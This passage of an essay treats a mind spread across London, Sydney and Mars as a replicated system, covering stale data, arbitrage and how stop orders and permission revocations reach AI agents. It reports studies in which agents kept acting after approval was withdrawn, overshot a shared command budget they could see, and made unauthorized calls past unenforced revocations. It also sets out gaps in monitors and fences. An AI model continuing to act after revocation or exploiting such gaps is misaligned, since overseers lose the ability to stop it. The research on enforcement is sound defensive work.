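These work when messages always arrive but at uncertain times. If messages may never arrive, even the eventual kind is impossible. Halpern and Moses proved that if a protocol guarantees that one general will eventually attack whenever the other does, neither ever attacks. The mind could still follow a schedule agreed before the link became unreliable, or resend messages and accept a small risk that one barrier will go up alone.

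Bratman's conditions for two people to share an intention include common knowledge of what each intends. If that condition also applied to the parts of one mind, the parts in London and on Mars could keep an intention they already shared during a partition, but they could not form a new one.

### Evidence from teams of AI agents

Each level of Khan's hierarchy for AI agents rules out one more error than the level below:

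| Level | Additional error it prevents |
|---|---|
| L0 | none |
| L1 | stale generation: an agent acts on a value that another changed while it was thinking |
| L2 | causal cascade: an agent keeps relying on work that someone has since cancelled |
| L3 | tool-effect reordering: an agent's actions take effect in the wrong order |
| L4 | phantom tool: an agent tries to use a tool that someone has removed |

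Khan chose this order for practical reasons, and 23 others would be equally valid. An agent that never cancels work but often loses tools might reasonably start with protection from the last error.

Khan ran three workflows 100 times each with the language model GPT-4o and measured how often stale generation occurred. It occurred in 1% of runs when a planner finished before an executor began, in 35% when three agents passed a support ticket along, and in 100% when an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changed it. Khan designed the first and last workflows as extremes, so their rates don't show how common the error is in real use.

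Whether agents share changeable data makes the biggest difference. In another test, the error appeared in 90 of 100 runs with a shared workspace and in none of 500 runs of five workflows without one. It also appeared in none of 600 public records of agent teams, but few of those records contained the kind of shared data it requires.

Stale information often made no difference to what an agent did. Khan gave agents with stale replicas the up-to-date value and checked whether their decisions changed. The decision changed in all 43 cases for the reviewer, 18 of 33 for an engineer resolving a ticket, and none of 100 for the editor, which was writing a definition that didn't depend on what it had read.

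Prevention added fairly little overhead. Checking at the end of each operation whether its inputs had changed increased the amount of language-model text by about 8% in one workflow and did not clearly increase it in the others. Locking raised the cost of the ticket workflow by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When many agents competed for the same data, each cancelled operation required about one extra generation.

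One version of the final check still missed 3% of ticket runs because it examined only operations that wrote something. In those runs, an agent read an old ticket, wrote nothing and passed the task on. A thought in a spread-out mind could mislead others in the same way without changing a stored belief.

#### Knowing the total is not enough

Heng tested teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier that shared a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see the live count, the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29, but four of five runs still went over. When the software blocked the 21st command, none did. Giving the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 also kept all five runs within the limit.

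Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the failure with a live count is informative. Heng's explanation starts from the fact that two agents sharing a budget of 10 can each validly spend 6 at the same time. A median overshoot of nine commands seems too large for that alone. More likely, the agents had the current total and kept issuing commands anyway. In that case, a stronger consistency model would not have helped, because the information was already up to date.

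An earlier version of the experiment failed for a different reason. Its safeguard counted something other than the commands the test scored, and teams ran 22 to 67 commands when the limit was 20. A mechanism that fully protects one invariant may not protect a very similar one at all.

#### Checking two sites at a time

Every pair of sites can also agree even when no joint plan is possible. Suppose London and Sydney agree to send their convoys by the same route, Sydney and Mars agree to do the same, and London and Mars agree to use different routes. Any two of these agreements can be kept, but not all three.

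Database theorists proved in the 1980s that pairwise checks are enough whenever the overlaps between the parts form a tree, but may not be if the overlaps form a loop. If London shares some items with Sydney and others with Mars, and Sydney and Mars share nothing else, checking each pair will find every conflict.

Heng found such hidden conflicts in 23 of 45 public networks of automatically matched vocabularies. Each link between two vocabularies looked correct, but a chain of links made two different terms in one vocabulary equivalent. In a further test, separate agents that each matched one pair of vocabularies left hidden conflicts in 9 of 40 tasks, and a pairwise check caught none of them. A single agent that saw everything left no conflicts. A check of the whole network removed the conflicts from all nine tasks, but the repairs also deleted some correct matches.

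Comparing a mind's sites two at a time might therefore show full agreement even when the mind has no plan it can carry out. The mind could remove the loops of sharing among its sites by having one site hold everything the others share, but relying on a single site would cause delays.

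## How outsiders can exploit out-of-date parts

In the examples so far, the sites disrupt one another's plans by accident. An outsider who knows that one site is working from a stale replica can disrupt those plans on purpose and profit. Traders do this to one another on financial markets, and economists have measured their profits.

### A stale price

Suppose two exchanges trade the same share. On each, someone is offering to buy it at £100.00 and someone is offering to sell it at £100.02. These offers are called quotes. Good news about the company reaches the first exchange, and the quotes there rise to £100.10 and £100.12. For the next 5 milliseconds, the quotes on the second exchange stay the same. In that time, a fast trader buys 1,000 shares on the second exchange at £100.02 and sells them on the first at £100.10, making £80 before fees. Whoever posted the old offer to sell tries to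 cancel it, but the cancellation arrives too late.

This is latency arbitrage, and it doesn't require secret information. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so even if every trader saw the news at the same instant, one trader's order would still reach the old quote first.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used millisecond data to study a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices normally move together, but over a millisecond the correlation disappears. The median arbitrage opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed. Traders had become faster, but prices still moved by as much as before, and the profit from each opportunity stayed about the same. The paper estimated that arbitrage between this pair was worth about $75 million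 a year.

Measuring the practice across a whole market requires data on the traders who were too late, which ordinary market records leave out. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. It counts a race whenever at least two participants tried to take or cancel a quote for the same share at the same price and almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

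A typical share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. Races made up 22% of trading volume, but the average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of them had lost money a second later. Total profits came to 42p for every £10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut by 17% what investors lose to the gap between buying and selling prices. Extending the results to share markets worldwide puts the amount at stake in races at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

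*Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026) cites a much smaller estimate by Bartlett and McCrary for US shares. A central service compiles the official best price from all the exchanges, and this price matched the one from faster data 97% of the time. Traders gained only $14.4 million from the differences on $3.7 trillion of trading. That is less than a tenth of the London rate, but it covers only one way of exploiting delay. Borrill also describes a study of British "dark pools", private markets that copy their prices from a public exchange and so trade on a replica. When the copied price was stale, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side 96–99% of the time.

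### Prices that change only when someone trades

An automated market maker is a program that holds a pool of two assets and calculates a price from the amounts it holds. Many run on the Ethereum blockchain, which processes trades in blocks every 12 seconds. The program receives no data about prices elsewhere, so when they change, its own price stays out of date until a trader takes advantage of it and so changes the amounts in the pool.

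*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) identifies 7.2 million such trades between August 2023 and March 2025. It estimates that 19 traders took $233.8 million, about $32 a trade, and that three of them took about three-quarters of it. The traders' matching deals on ordinary exchanges are not public, so the estimate depends on inferring when each trader made them.

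*Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026) restates a standard formula for the loss rate of a pool with equal values of two assets. The rate is σ²*V*/8, where *V* is the pool's value and σ measures how much the price fluctuates. The formula assumes infinitely short blocks, so it has no term for delay. The pool still loses because it gets new price information only from outsiders' trades.

The formula also assumes that prices move smoothly. In *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026) applied a smooth model to one large pool in September 2025, and it predicted arbitrage profits of $48 a day. A model with sudden jumps predicted $1,454, much closer to the roughly $2,030 a day they estimate traders paid to have their transactions processed first.

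*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) compared four pools with a faster exchange from June to August 2026. Updating a price every second instead of every 12 would make the average gap that each update has to close 84.5% smaller. The reduction would be only 71.1% if prices moved in many small random steps, but the price did not change in 73% of seconds.

### Selling one site what another has discarded

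The mind could lose money in the same way. Suppose it owns 100 electronic permits to use the bridge, and both London and Sydney value them at £60 each. At noon London learns that the bridge will probably close and sells all 100 to a dealer for £10 each. Before London's message reaches Sydney, the dealer sells them to Sydney for £60 each. The mind has its permits back and is £5,000 poorer, whether or not the bridge closes.

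In decision theory, a money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, ending up with what it had at the start but less money. The usual example is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It will pay a little for each swap and repeat the cycle forever.

London would rather have £10 than a permit, Sydney would rather have a permit than £60, and both would rather have £60 than £10. These preferences form a circle only when pooled, so the mind as a whole is certain to lose money even though each site is coherent at every moment.

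This pump differs from the textbook case in that it stops when London's message arrives and neither site could have found the problem by examining its own preferences. It also differs from an ordinary change of mind, in which a person might sell a permit for £10, hear that the bridge will stay open after all, and buy it back for £60. That person loses £50 too, but nobody could have guaranteed the loss beforehand, whereas the dealer could because both prices were available at once.

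An outsider can also collect the same debt twice, much as the couple overdrew their joint account. If the mind owes a haulier a £500 refund, the haulier can claim it in London while a partner claims it in Sydney, and both sites will pay.

### What the outsider needs

These schemes work only under certain conditions:

1. The outsider can deal with both sites before one hears from the other.
2. The trades are binding. If the mind could cancel the second refund the next day, it would lose nothing.
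3. The sites share one purse, so that a gain in London doesn't belong to somebody else.

The permit trade also requires one site's buying price to exceed another's selling price by enough to cover the outsider's costs. The simulated trader in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) follows this rule. It watches two exchanges without delay and acts when the best buying price on one exceeds the best selling price on the other by a set percentage.

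A real dealer has to get the news from London to Sydney in less than 85 milliseconds. This is possible because light is about a third slower in fibre than in a vacuum, so a signal sent through the air or space by the shortest practical route could take about 57 milliseconds. Aquilina and colleagues mention a 2021 report of dedicated satellite links between financial centres in North America, Europe and Asia. Nobody can outrun a radio message to Mars, but London might take several seconds to write its message, and a dealer with a simpler one ready could get it there first.

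It may seem best to wait somewhere between the sites. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, studied pairs of related prices on distant exchanges, each of which tends to return to its usual level. Under simplifying assumptions, the best place to trade from is a fraction

*a*₂ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂)

of the way from the first exchange to the second, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the speeds at which the two prices return. If the first price returns three times as fast, the best place is a quarter of the way along. They mapped these points for every pair among 52 exchanges, using turnover to estimate the speeds, and many of the points are in the ocean.

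Being at the midpoint helps less against a mind that updates promptly. A dealer halfway between London and Sydney hears from both after 42.5 milliseconds, but an order takes another 42.5 milliseconds to arrive, so if everyone uses fibre, it arrives at the same moment as the other site's own message. The midpoint is valuable in markets because related prices can differ for much longer. For shares listed in two countries, a price gap can take one to five days to halve.

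Wissner-Gross and Freer point out that two partners, one at each exchange, could imitate a trader in the middle by following a plan made in advance. But neither partner could react to what the other had just seen, so the outsiders would have the same difficulty as the mind. The double refund avoids this difficulty because the partners only have to agree on a time. With one partner in London and the other on Mars, they would have 10 minutes to do it instead of 85 milliseconds.

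### A limit on the loss

For the permit trade, the loss depends on how far behind a site is, how fast it trades and how much margin it charges. Suppose Sydney's replica is always *d* seconds behind London. Let *Z* be the change in London's valuation over the last *d* seconds, *s* the margin Sydney takes on each permit, and λ the largest number of permits it will trade in a second. Adadurov and colleagues calculate the expected loss on one order from a better-informed trader as the average of |*Z*| − *s*, counting it as zero when the margin covers the change. Multiplying by the trading rate gives a bound:

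average loss per second ≤ λ × E[max(|*Z*| − *s*, 0)],

where E means the average over time. The limit λ has to apply at every moment. If it were only an average, outsiders could save their orders for the moments when the price was most out of date.

Suppose London's valuation changes by £50 once an hour, Sydney's margin is £5, and each site trades at most 100 permits a second:

| Stale site | Delay | Most permits traded at the old price | Greatest loss per hour |
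|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 85 milliseconds | 8.5 on average | £382.50 |
| Mars | 10 minutes | 60,000 | £2.7 million |

Here the loss grows in proportion to the delay, because the changes are sudden and rare. A margin of £50 would eliminate the loss. But no margin can prevent a double refund, because the price hasn't changed. Each extra site that pays the refund costs the mind the full £500.

### Defences and their costs

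The most direct defence is to send updates sooner. Sydney can also read every message waiting from London before it accepts an order. This takes almost no extra work, but it helps only when the update and the order arrive together. Faster updates don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. Adadurov and colleagues cite simulations in which shortening the trading interval from 12 seconds to one increased the number of arbitrage trades by 535%.

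Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price, so traders would compete on price instead of speed. For the mind, batching alone isn't enough, because London might change its valuation just before Sydney closed a batch. Sydney would have to close the batch, wait another 85 milliseconds for London's news up to that moment, and then set the price. A customer would wait up to 185 milliseconds. On Mars, every customer would wait more than 10 minutes. Consistency usually requires this kind of delay. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) similarly criticizes artificial delays because they hold up all participants and may be inefficient when some are much farther away than others.

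Wider margins keep trade immediate, but honest customers then pay for the losses to dishonest ones. Suppose one order in five comes from an outsider who knows London's latest valuation, and one time in ten that valuation has just moved by £50. Sydney then breaks even with a margin of about £1.22. Adadurov and colleagues show that when values change in many small random steps, the break-even margin grows with the square root of the delay, so Mars would need a margin about 84 times as wide as Sydney's.

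A site could also turn away customers who seem too well informed. By the same paper's estimate, a market maker that updates every 12 seconds would have to reject at least 84.5% of informed orders to match the prices of one that updates every second. This assumes the market maker never rejects an honest customer by mistake.

Limits for each site, like the budget split in advance, cap the damage without making a site wait before each trade. If Mars may trade only 100 permits before it next hears from London, it can lose at most £4,500 on one £50 change, instead of £2.7 million. Whoever wants the 101st permit has to wait until then. Limits also help with refunds if the mind chooses in advance which site will pay each one.

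Finally, a site can ask London for confirmation before making a large commitment. This takes 170 milliseconds for Sydney and 20 minutes for Mars. London must also reserve the item until the deal is complete, or its answer may be out of date too. Small deals could go ahead without confirmation, but outsiders would then split large orders into small ones, so the rule has to count the total.

A sensible mind might accept some of these losses. If slowing every sale in Sydney would lose it more than £382.50 an hour in business, it would do better to let the dealers keep their profit.

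### Exploitability as a measure of disunity

Someone who can't inspect a mind's replicas could still test whether its parts are exploitable. This test has the advantage of ignoring harmless disagreements. If the Sydney replica has an old weather report that doesn't affect anything it does, nobody can make money from the discrepancy.

But two separate people would fail the same test. If Alice sells the dealer a permit for £10 and Bob buys it from him for £60, the dealer makes £50 and the record of trades looks just like the mind's. We don't call Alice and Bob jointly irrational, because they have no shared money to lose. Even sharing money wouldn't make them one mind, since a married couple with a joint account is still two people. The test therefore can't establish that London and Sydney are one agent, though it can show how badly they coordinate if we already have reason to treat their gains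 and losses as belonging to one agent.

A perfectly unified mind can also lose to someone who knows more than it does, so a loss is evidence of disunity only if the mind already had the relevant information at another site. Avoiding losses doesn't prove that a mind is unified either, since three sites that never exchanged a message would lose nothing if they refused to trade or if their margins were wide enough.

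The size of the loss is misleading for another reason. In the futures market, the typical opportunity lasted about one-fourteenth as long in 2011 as in 2005, while the profit from each stayed the same. Judged by profit per opportunity, the two prices were no better coordinated, even though they came back into line much sooner. By contrast, *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026), a study of arbitrage on cryptocurrency exchanges, reports that profits per trade fell as the time between the two steps dropped from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10 for most trades of one common type on Binance. Losses also depend on how the world changes. The two models of the Ethereum pool gave losses that differed thirtyfold because one included sudden price jumps, although the pool received its news the same way in both.

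A better test would measure the delay itself. A tester could give London some news that affects the value of a permit, then ask Sydney for its price every few milliseconds and record when the price changes. That would show how long the two sites can act on different beliefs, whether or not anyone is making money from the difference.

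## Changing goals and stopping a system whose parts hear at different times

The delay that leaves Sydney with an old price also lets a mind keep working after someone has told it to stop. Suppose the mind runs a mine on Mars, and at noon London decides to stop the digging. This decision, like a new goal, is a write to an item that every site should consult before it acts. Mars keeps digging until the news arrives, for the same reason that it keeps believing the bridge is open.

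However, stopping takes more than updating a belief. The mind has finished changing its belief about the bridge once every replica reads "closed", but the drills may still be running when they all read "stop".

### From the order to the last effect

It helps to separate four moments:

| Moment | What has happened | Time | When London can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | London has recorded the order | 12:00 | 12:00 |
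| Received | Mars has stored the order | 12:10 | 12:20 |
| Enforced | the machines on Mars refuse new work | 12:11 | 12:21 |
| No further effects | the last drill already running has finished its hole | 12:45 | 12:55 |

Each consistency level makes a different promise about the order:

| Level | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | once London's write has ended, no later check at any site returns "dig" | how long the write or the check takes |
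| Sequential consistency | all sites put the stop in the same place among the mind's other writes | how long Mars goes on reading "dig" |
| Causal consistency | a site that sees a write made because of the stop also sees the stop | how long Mars goes on reading "dig", and whether the stop comes before or after concurrent orders |
| Eventual consistency | if writing stops and messages get through, all replicas come to hold the same order | how long that takes, and which order they end up with |

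Linearizability comes closest to making the first three moments coincide, but the mind has to wait. If London's write ends only when Mars has confirmed it, the stop isn't complete until 12:20, and it can't be completed during a partition. If Mars instead checks with London before every action, London can issue the stop at once, but the mine has to shut down during a partition.

Eventual consistency can even lose the stop. If Mars writes "dig faster" at 12:05 and the mind uses last-writer-wins, every site will end up with Mars's order. A safer merge rule would let a stop override any concurrent order, so only a site that had seen the stop could cancel it.

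No level covers the fourth moment. Consistency models concern reads and writes, and a drill that is already turning doesn't read anything.

### Withdrawing a permission before adding something new

Causal order matters most when someone withdraws a permission and then relies on the withdrawal. Google stores the permissions for services such as Drive and YouTube in a system called Zanzibar. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system handles millions of requests a second and answers 95% of them within 10 milliseconds.

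Pang and colleagues give an example of what they call the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can see a folder, then asks Charlie to put new documents in it. If a data centre has the new documents but still uses the old list, Bob can read them.

Alice may have asked Charlie in person, so the system can't work out the order of events only from the messages it carries. Zanzibar uses a database that timestamps each write and gives causes earlier timestamps than their effects, even when a conversation outside the system connects them.

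When Charlie saves a document, Zanzibar checks his permission against the latest list and issues a token containing a time later than every earlier change to the permissions. Drive stores the token with the document. When someone later asks to see the document, Zanzibar checks the request against a list at least as recent as the token's time. A data centre can usually do this with its own replica, which is faster than checking every request against the latest list worldwide.

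A mind could attach such tokens to its instructions. Suppose London withdraws a contractor's access to the mine's plans, then asks Sydney to add a newly found seam of ore to them. If the updated plans carried a token, Mars could not show the seam to the contractor until it had heard about the withdrawal, even if London's message arrived late.

But the token protects only new material. Bob may still be able to open the folder's old documents for a while, and Mars may keep showing the contractor the old plans. Similarly, a token on a new instruction prevents Mars from carrying it out under an old permission, but it doesn't make Mars stop following its old instructions any sooner.

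Causal order can also determine which of a site's past writes should survive. *GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026) describes replicated data whose permissions users can withdraw without a central authority. Replicas keep writes that happened before the withdrawal. They reject writes that came after it or were concurrent with it, and remove any they have already applied.

In the paper's example, Alice withdraws Eve's access after someone steals Eve's tablet. The system keeps an update from Eve that Alice had already seen but discards one that Alice had not, although Eve herself might have made it before the theft.

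If London stopped Mars this way at noon, London would have seen only what Mars wrote before 11:50. The sites would therefore discard everything Mars wrote between 11:50 and 12:10. At 100 writes a second, that is 120,000 writes, half of which Mars made before London issued the order. All the sites would agree on the remaining records, but discarding the others wouldn't undo Mars's physical actions, such as digging holes.

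### Planning under one goal and acting under another

Suppose Mars plans convoys for the bridge and London dispatches them. The mind's goal is to be careful, so London checks every plan against the bridge's weight limit. The mind then changes its goal to dispatching lorries as fast as possible. Mars will check the weights while it plans, and London will send the lorries at once. Either arrangement keeps overloaded lorries off the bridge.

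London switches goals at noon. News of the change reaches Mars at 12:10, and the last plan Mars makes under the old goal reaches London at 12:20. For those 20 minutes, London dispatches lorries that nobody has checked. Causal consistency allows this because Mars's plans and London's change are concurrent.

Each site follows the goal it has, but the mind as a whole follows neither. Comparing the replicas would not always reveal this. By 12:11, for example, both sites have the new goal, but London will still receive unchecked plans for another nine minutes.

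Switching at an agreed time doesn't solve the problem either. If both sites changed at one o'clock, plans that Mars had sent just before then would reach London until 1:10. Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Abstractions for Network Update*, studied the same difficulty in computer networks, where packets of data are in transit while switches change their rules. They wanted each packet to follow the old rules or the new ones, "but never a mixture of the two". Their general method would work like this for the convoys:

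1. Every plan carries the version number of the goal behind it.
2. London installs the new rules alongside the old ones and applies whichever set matches the plan's number.
3. Once London is ready, Mars starts planning under the new goal and marks its plans with the new number.
4. When the last old plan has arrived, London deletes the old rules.

Reitblatt and colleagues prove that if a property of each packet's path holds under both sets of rules, it also holds throughout the change. So no lorry would cross unchecked. But the proof covers each packet separately, so it would not guarantee that several convoys, some planned under each goal, stay within a limit on their total weight.

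This method deliberately lets old plans finish under the old goal. That suits an ordinary change, but if London gave up the old goal because it was dangerous, London should reject those plans. A change of goal therefore needs an instruction about what to do with unfinished work.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator, describes how one company lost money by running two versions of a program at once. Knight ran the program on eight servers to send customers' share orders to the market. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. On the eighth server, the marker still switched on Power Peg.

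Power Peg no longer counted how many shares it had traded, because Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting it. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the requests were complete, but this information never reached the program sending the orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer requests in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

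To fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers. This made all eight servers consistent, but on the faulty version, so more orders activated Power Peg. Stopping the servers would have prevented this, but the SEC found that the company had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market.

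### Four ways to withdraw a permission

A site that may act only with a valid permission will stop when it loses that permission. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares four ways of revoking AI agents' permissions. Parakhin works for Okta, which sells software for managing identities and permissions.

Let *v* be the number of actions an agent takes per unit of time and *d* the time a message takes to reach it. The last column gives the results of a simulation published in March 2026:

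| Method | How it works | Most actions after withdrawal | Simulated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | the issuer tells every agent | *v* × *d* | 500 |
| Check on use | the agent asks whether its permission is still valid, at intervals of *c* | *v* × (*d* + *c*) | 2,400 |
| Expiry by time | the permission ends after a time *T* unless someone renews it | *v* × *T* | 6,000 |
| Expiry by count | the permission ends after *n* actions unless someone renews it | *n* | 50 |

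The simulated agent took 100 actions per unit of time. Messages took 5 units, checks were 23 units apart, permissions lasted 60 units, and the limit by count was 50 actions. All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario was random. They confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real systems. The figure for checking uses a message delay of 1 unit instead of 5. A delay of 5 units would have given a limit of 2,800 actions.

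Only the limit by count allows the same number of actions however fast the agent works. A faster agent uses up its 50 actions sooner, but it can't take a 51st without asking.

The ranking changed in Parakhin's other scenarios. With ten slower agents that passed permissions down a chain, broadcast allowed the fewest unauthorized actions, an average of 15, while the other methods allowed between 30 and 35. When software detected unusual behaviour and withdrew the permission automatically, checking allowed about 11 unauthorized actions, the count 16, broadcast 108 and expiry by time 2,951.

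A limit on the number of actions also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten permissions could take ten times as many actions as an agent with one. The limit doesn't restrict how much harm each action does, and an agent that loses a permission keeps the information it has already read.

### The methods on Mars

Suppose the mine carries out 100 actions a second. London's broadcast takes 10 minutes to arrive, so Mars carries out 60,000 actions after London issues the stop. A budget of 50 actions would limit the excess to 50, but Mars would use it up in half a second and then wait 20 minutes for London to renew it. The mine would be idle more than 99.9% of the time. Parakhin puts the overhead of renewal at only 2% for a budget of 50, but that figure assumes an agent can renew its permission locally in one unit of time.

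| Method | Most actions after noon | Time Mars can work | If the link fails just before noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 60,000 | 100% | Mars digs until the link returns |
| Asking London before each action | 1 | less than 0.001% | Mars stops after at most one action |
| Permission for one hour, with no broadcast | 360,000 | 100%, if renewals arrive in time | Mars stops by one o'clock |
| Budget of 50 | 50 | 0.04% | Mars stops after at most 50 actions |
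| Budget of 120,000 | 120,000 | 50% | Mars stops after at most 120,000 actions |

London could avoid the idle time by sending permits before Mars asks for them. Suppose it sends 100 a second, each valid only for the second in which it arrives. Mars can then work without a break. If London stops sending permits at noon, those already in transit allow 60,000 more actions, and Mars runs out at 12:10. This stops Mars no sooner than a broadcast would, but it doesn't depend on a stop order reaching Mars.

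Nothing London does at noon can affect Mars before 12:10, so no method can reduce the excess below 60,000 while letting Mars work at full speed. PACELC describes this trade-off for a working link.

The mind can settle this separately for each kind of action, as with its stored items. It might let Mars drill with a continuous supply of permits but require confirmation from London before each explosion. If Mars sets off only two or three explosions a week, a 20-minute wait hardly matters.

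### Checking at the moment of action

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time a site acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this with AI agents that fixed software bugs and then published the results. In twelve cases, someone withdrew the agent's approval before it published, while the code and its destination stayed the same. A service that checked only for changes to the code and its destination published all twelve, but one that checked the approval in the same step as publishing published none.

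The instructions also named a test site that the agents had separate permission to use. When the second service refused to publish, the agents used the test site in eleven of the twelve cases. So agents can still do useful work after a refusal if they have separate permission for another option.

In a separate test with five language models, timely notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by three of the models and a smaller share of those by the other two. Without notice, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. This suggests that the drills on Mars should check the permission themselves instead of relying on the part of the mind that plans the digging.

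It is difficult to combine approval and action in a single step when one service grants the approval and another carries out the action. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. The second service uses up the reservation as it acts, and refuses to act if the evidence is missing. A reservation from London would have to last more than 10 minutes to be usable on Mars, and London could not recall it in time if it reversed its decision just after sending it.

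### Delivered but not enforced

So far the example has treated Mars as a single machine. In practice, the computer that receives London's order might have to pass it on to hundreds of others. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this last step in October 2026, using gateways, which are programs that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. They divide the withdrawal of a permission into six stages:

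| Stage | What has happened | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | the issuer has recorded the withdrawal | issued |
| C1 | the sender has put the message in a queue | issued |
| C2 | the receiver has acknowledged the message | received |
| C3 | the receiver has checked and stored it | received |
| C4 | every gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the agent | enforced |
| C5 | no forbidden action has taken effect during a set period | no further effects |

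Liu and colleagues set up 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways and two receivers that each passed messages to four gateways. They blocked the connection from the second receiver to its gateways and left everything else working. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each withdrawal, so delivery appeared successful to the issuer.

After each withdrawal, a program replayed 225 tool calls. In each of the 30 trials with the blocked connection, 112 of the calls took effect, creating files or database entries. These were exactly the calls assigned to the four gateways that had not received notice of the withdrawal. No calls took effect when messages got through normally, or after the researchers restored the connection. The results were the same on a second set of 16 machines.

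The experiment shows that half the system can carry on as before even after a delivery is confirmed. The proportion, 49.78%, follows from how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

They also prove that no monitor limited to the first four stages can reliably tell whether a withdrawal is complete. Two runs can have identical records up to C3. In one, every gateway goes on to refuse the agent. In the other, one gateway never receives the withdrawal, and a forbidden action takes effect. The monitor must give the same answer for both, so it can't confirm the first without also wrongly confirming the second.

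Confirmation from every gateway is not always enough either. In an audit of eight test cases, a rule that treated storage by the receiver as completion was wrong in seven. A rule that required only the gateways' confirmations was wrong in five, for example when a forbidden action had already taken effect. Liu and colleagues' monitor, which checked all six stages, made no mistakes. It also kept a violation on record after a late confirmation arrived. But its verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period listed in advance.

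In a further test, an AI agent chose its own next steps. When all the gateways enforced the withdrawal, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the withdrawal was stored but not enforced, the agent made 344 calls in the same number of runs, and 145 changes took effect. Enforcement therefore also reduced how many calls the agent attempted.

A second route for missed messages can help. In a model of 1,000 gateways with 20% of the usual deliveries suppressed, gateways with an independent repair route accepted an average of 0.9 forbidden calls each, compared with 50.5 for gateways that periodically read a shared log. With 50% suppressed, the average with the repair route was still only 1.7, but the route exceeded the study's message limit.

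### Work already handed to someone else

A site can stop completely while work it started continues elsewhere. Suppose that at 11:59 Mars asks Sydney to order explosives for the mine, and the request reaches Sydney at 12:09. If London asks both sites for their unfinished tasks while the request is in transit, Mars can correctly report that it has passed the request on, and Sydney can correctly report that it has not received one.

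*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) describes many forms of leftover work, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and permissions given to other agents. All of these may remain after the original program is ended or its password is withdrawn. Cancelling a task often means only that the system has accepted a request to cancel it.

In their method, the issuer first withdraws the original permission, so that nobody can create new tasks under it. Every service that can carry out an action then installs what they call a fence, which blocks any later action that depends on the old permission. Finally, the system accounts for every message in transit and every action a service accepted before its fence was in place. Here Sydney could install its fence just after noon and refuse Mars's request when it arrived at 12:09.

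The fence should not stop unrelated work. Sydney might be ordering the same explosives for a tunnel on Earth, under a separate permission. Zhu and Wang let such a task continue only if the system explicitly moves it to a valid permission that doesn't depend on the old one.

They tested the method on a single computer with simulated services, using an action scheduled before the stop. The action still went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case where the issuer withdrew the permission without a fence. The action failed in both cases with a fence, after a restart, and when another process was using out-of-date information. These 7 cases, from a full set of 17, demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how reliable it would be across real services.

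Their system gives one of three verdicts: the old permission can have no further effects, it still can, or nobody can tell which. Waiting longer never turns the third verdict into the first. If London hears nothing from Mars, it should not conclude that the digging has stopped.

Yu and colleagues, whose purchasing agent completed an order after its approval was no longer valid, also allow an undetermined verdict. They distinguish acting on a replaced approval from failing to correct that mistake. An agent that cancels the order before the deadline has fulfilled its duty to correct the mistake, but it still made one. The cancellation must also last. In one pair of runs, two agents made the same repair to a security setting, and both would look successful in a record that ended there, although a later change undid one of the repairs.

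Human judges examined 360 ordinary runs and found violations in 43, none in 288, and too little evidence to decide in 29. Most violations involved unsupported assumptions, so the figures don't measure how often agents continue after losing an approval.

### What a site should do when it hears nothing

During the two-week partition, Mars can't tell whether London has ordered a stop. It can halt the mine until it hears from London, or keep mining until it receives an order to stop.

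Halting also helps London. If Mars's permission expires at one o'clock and the drills reliably enforce the limit, London knows without a message that no new digging can start after one. London can't know whether Mars is still digging until the link returns if Mars carries on by default.

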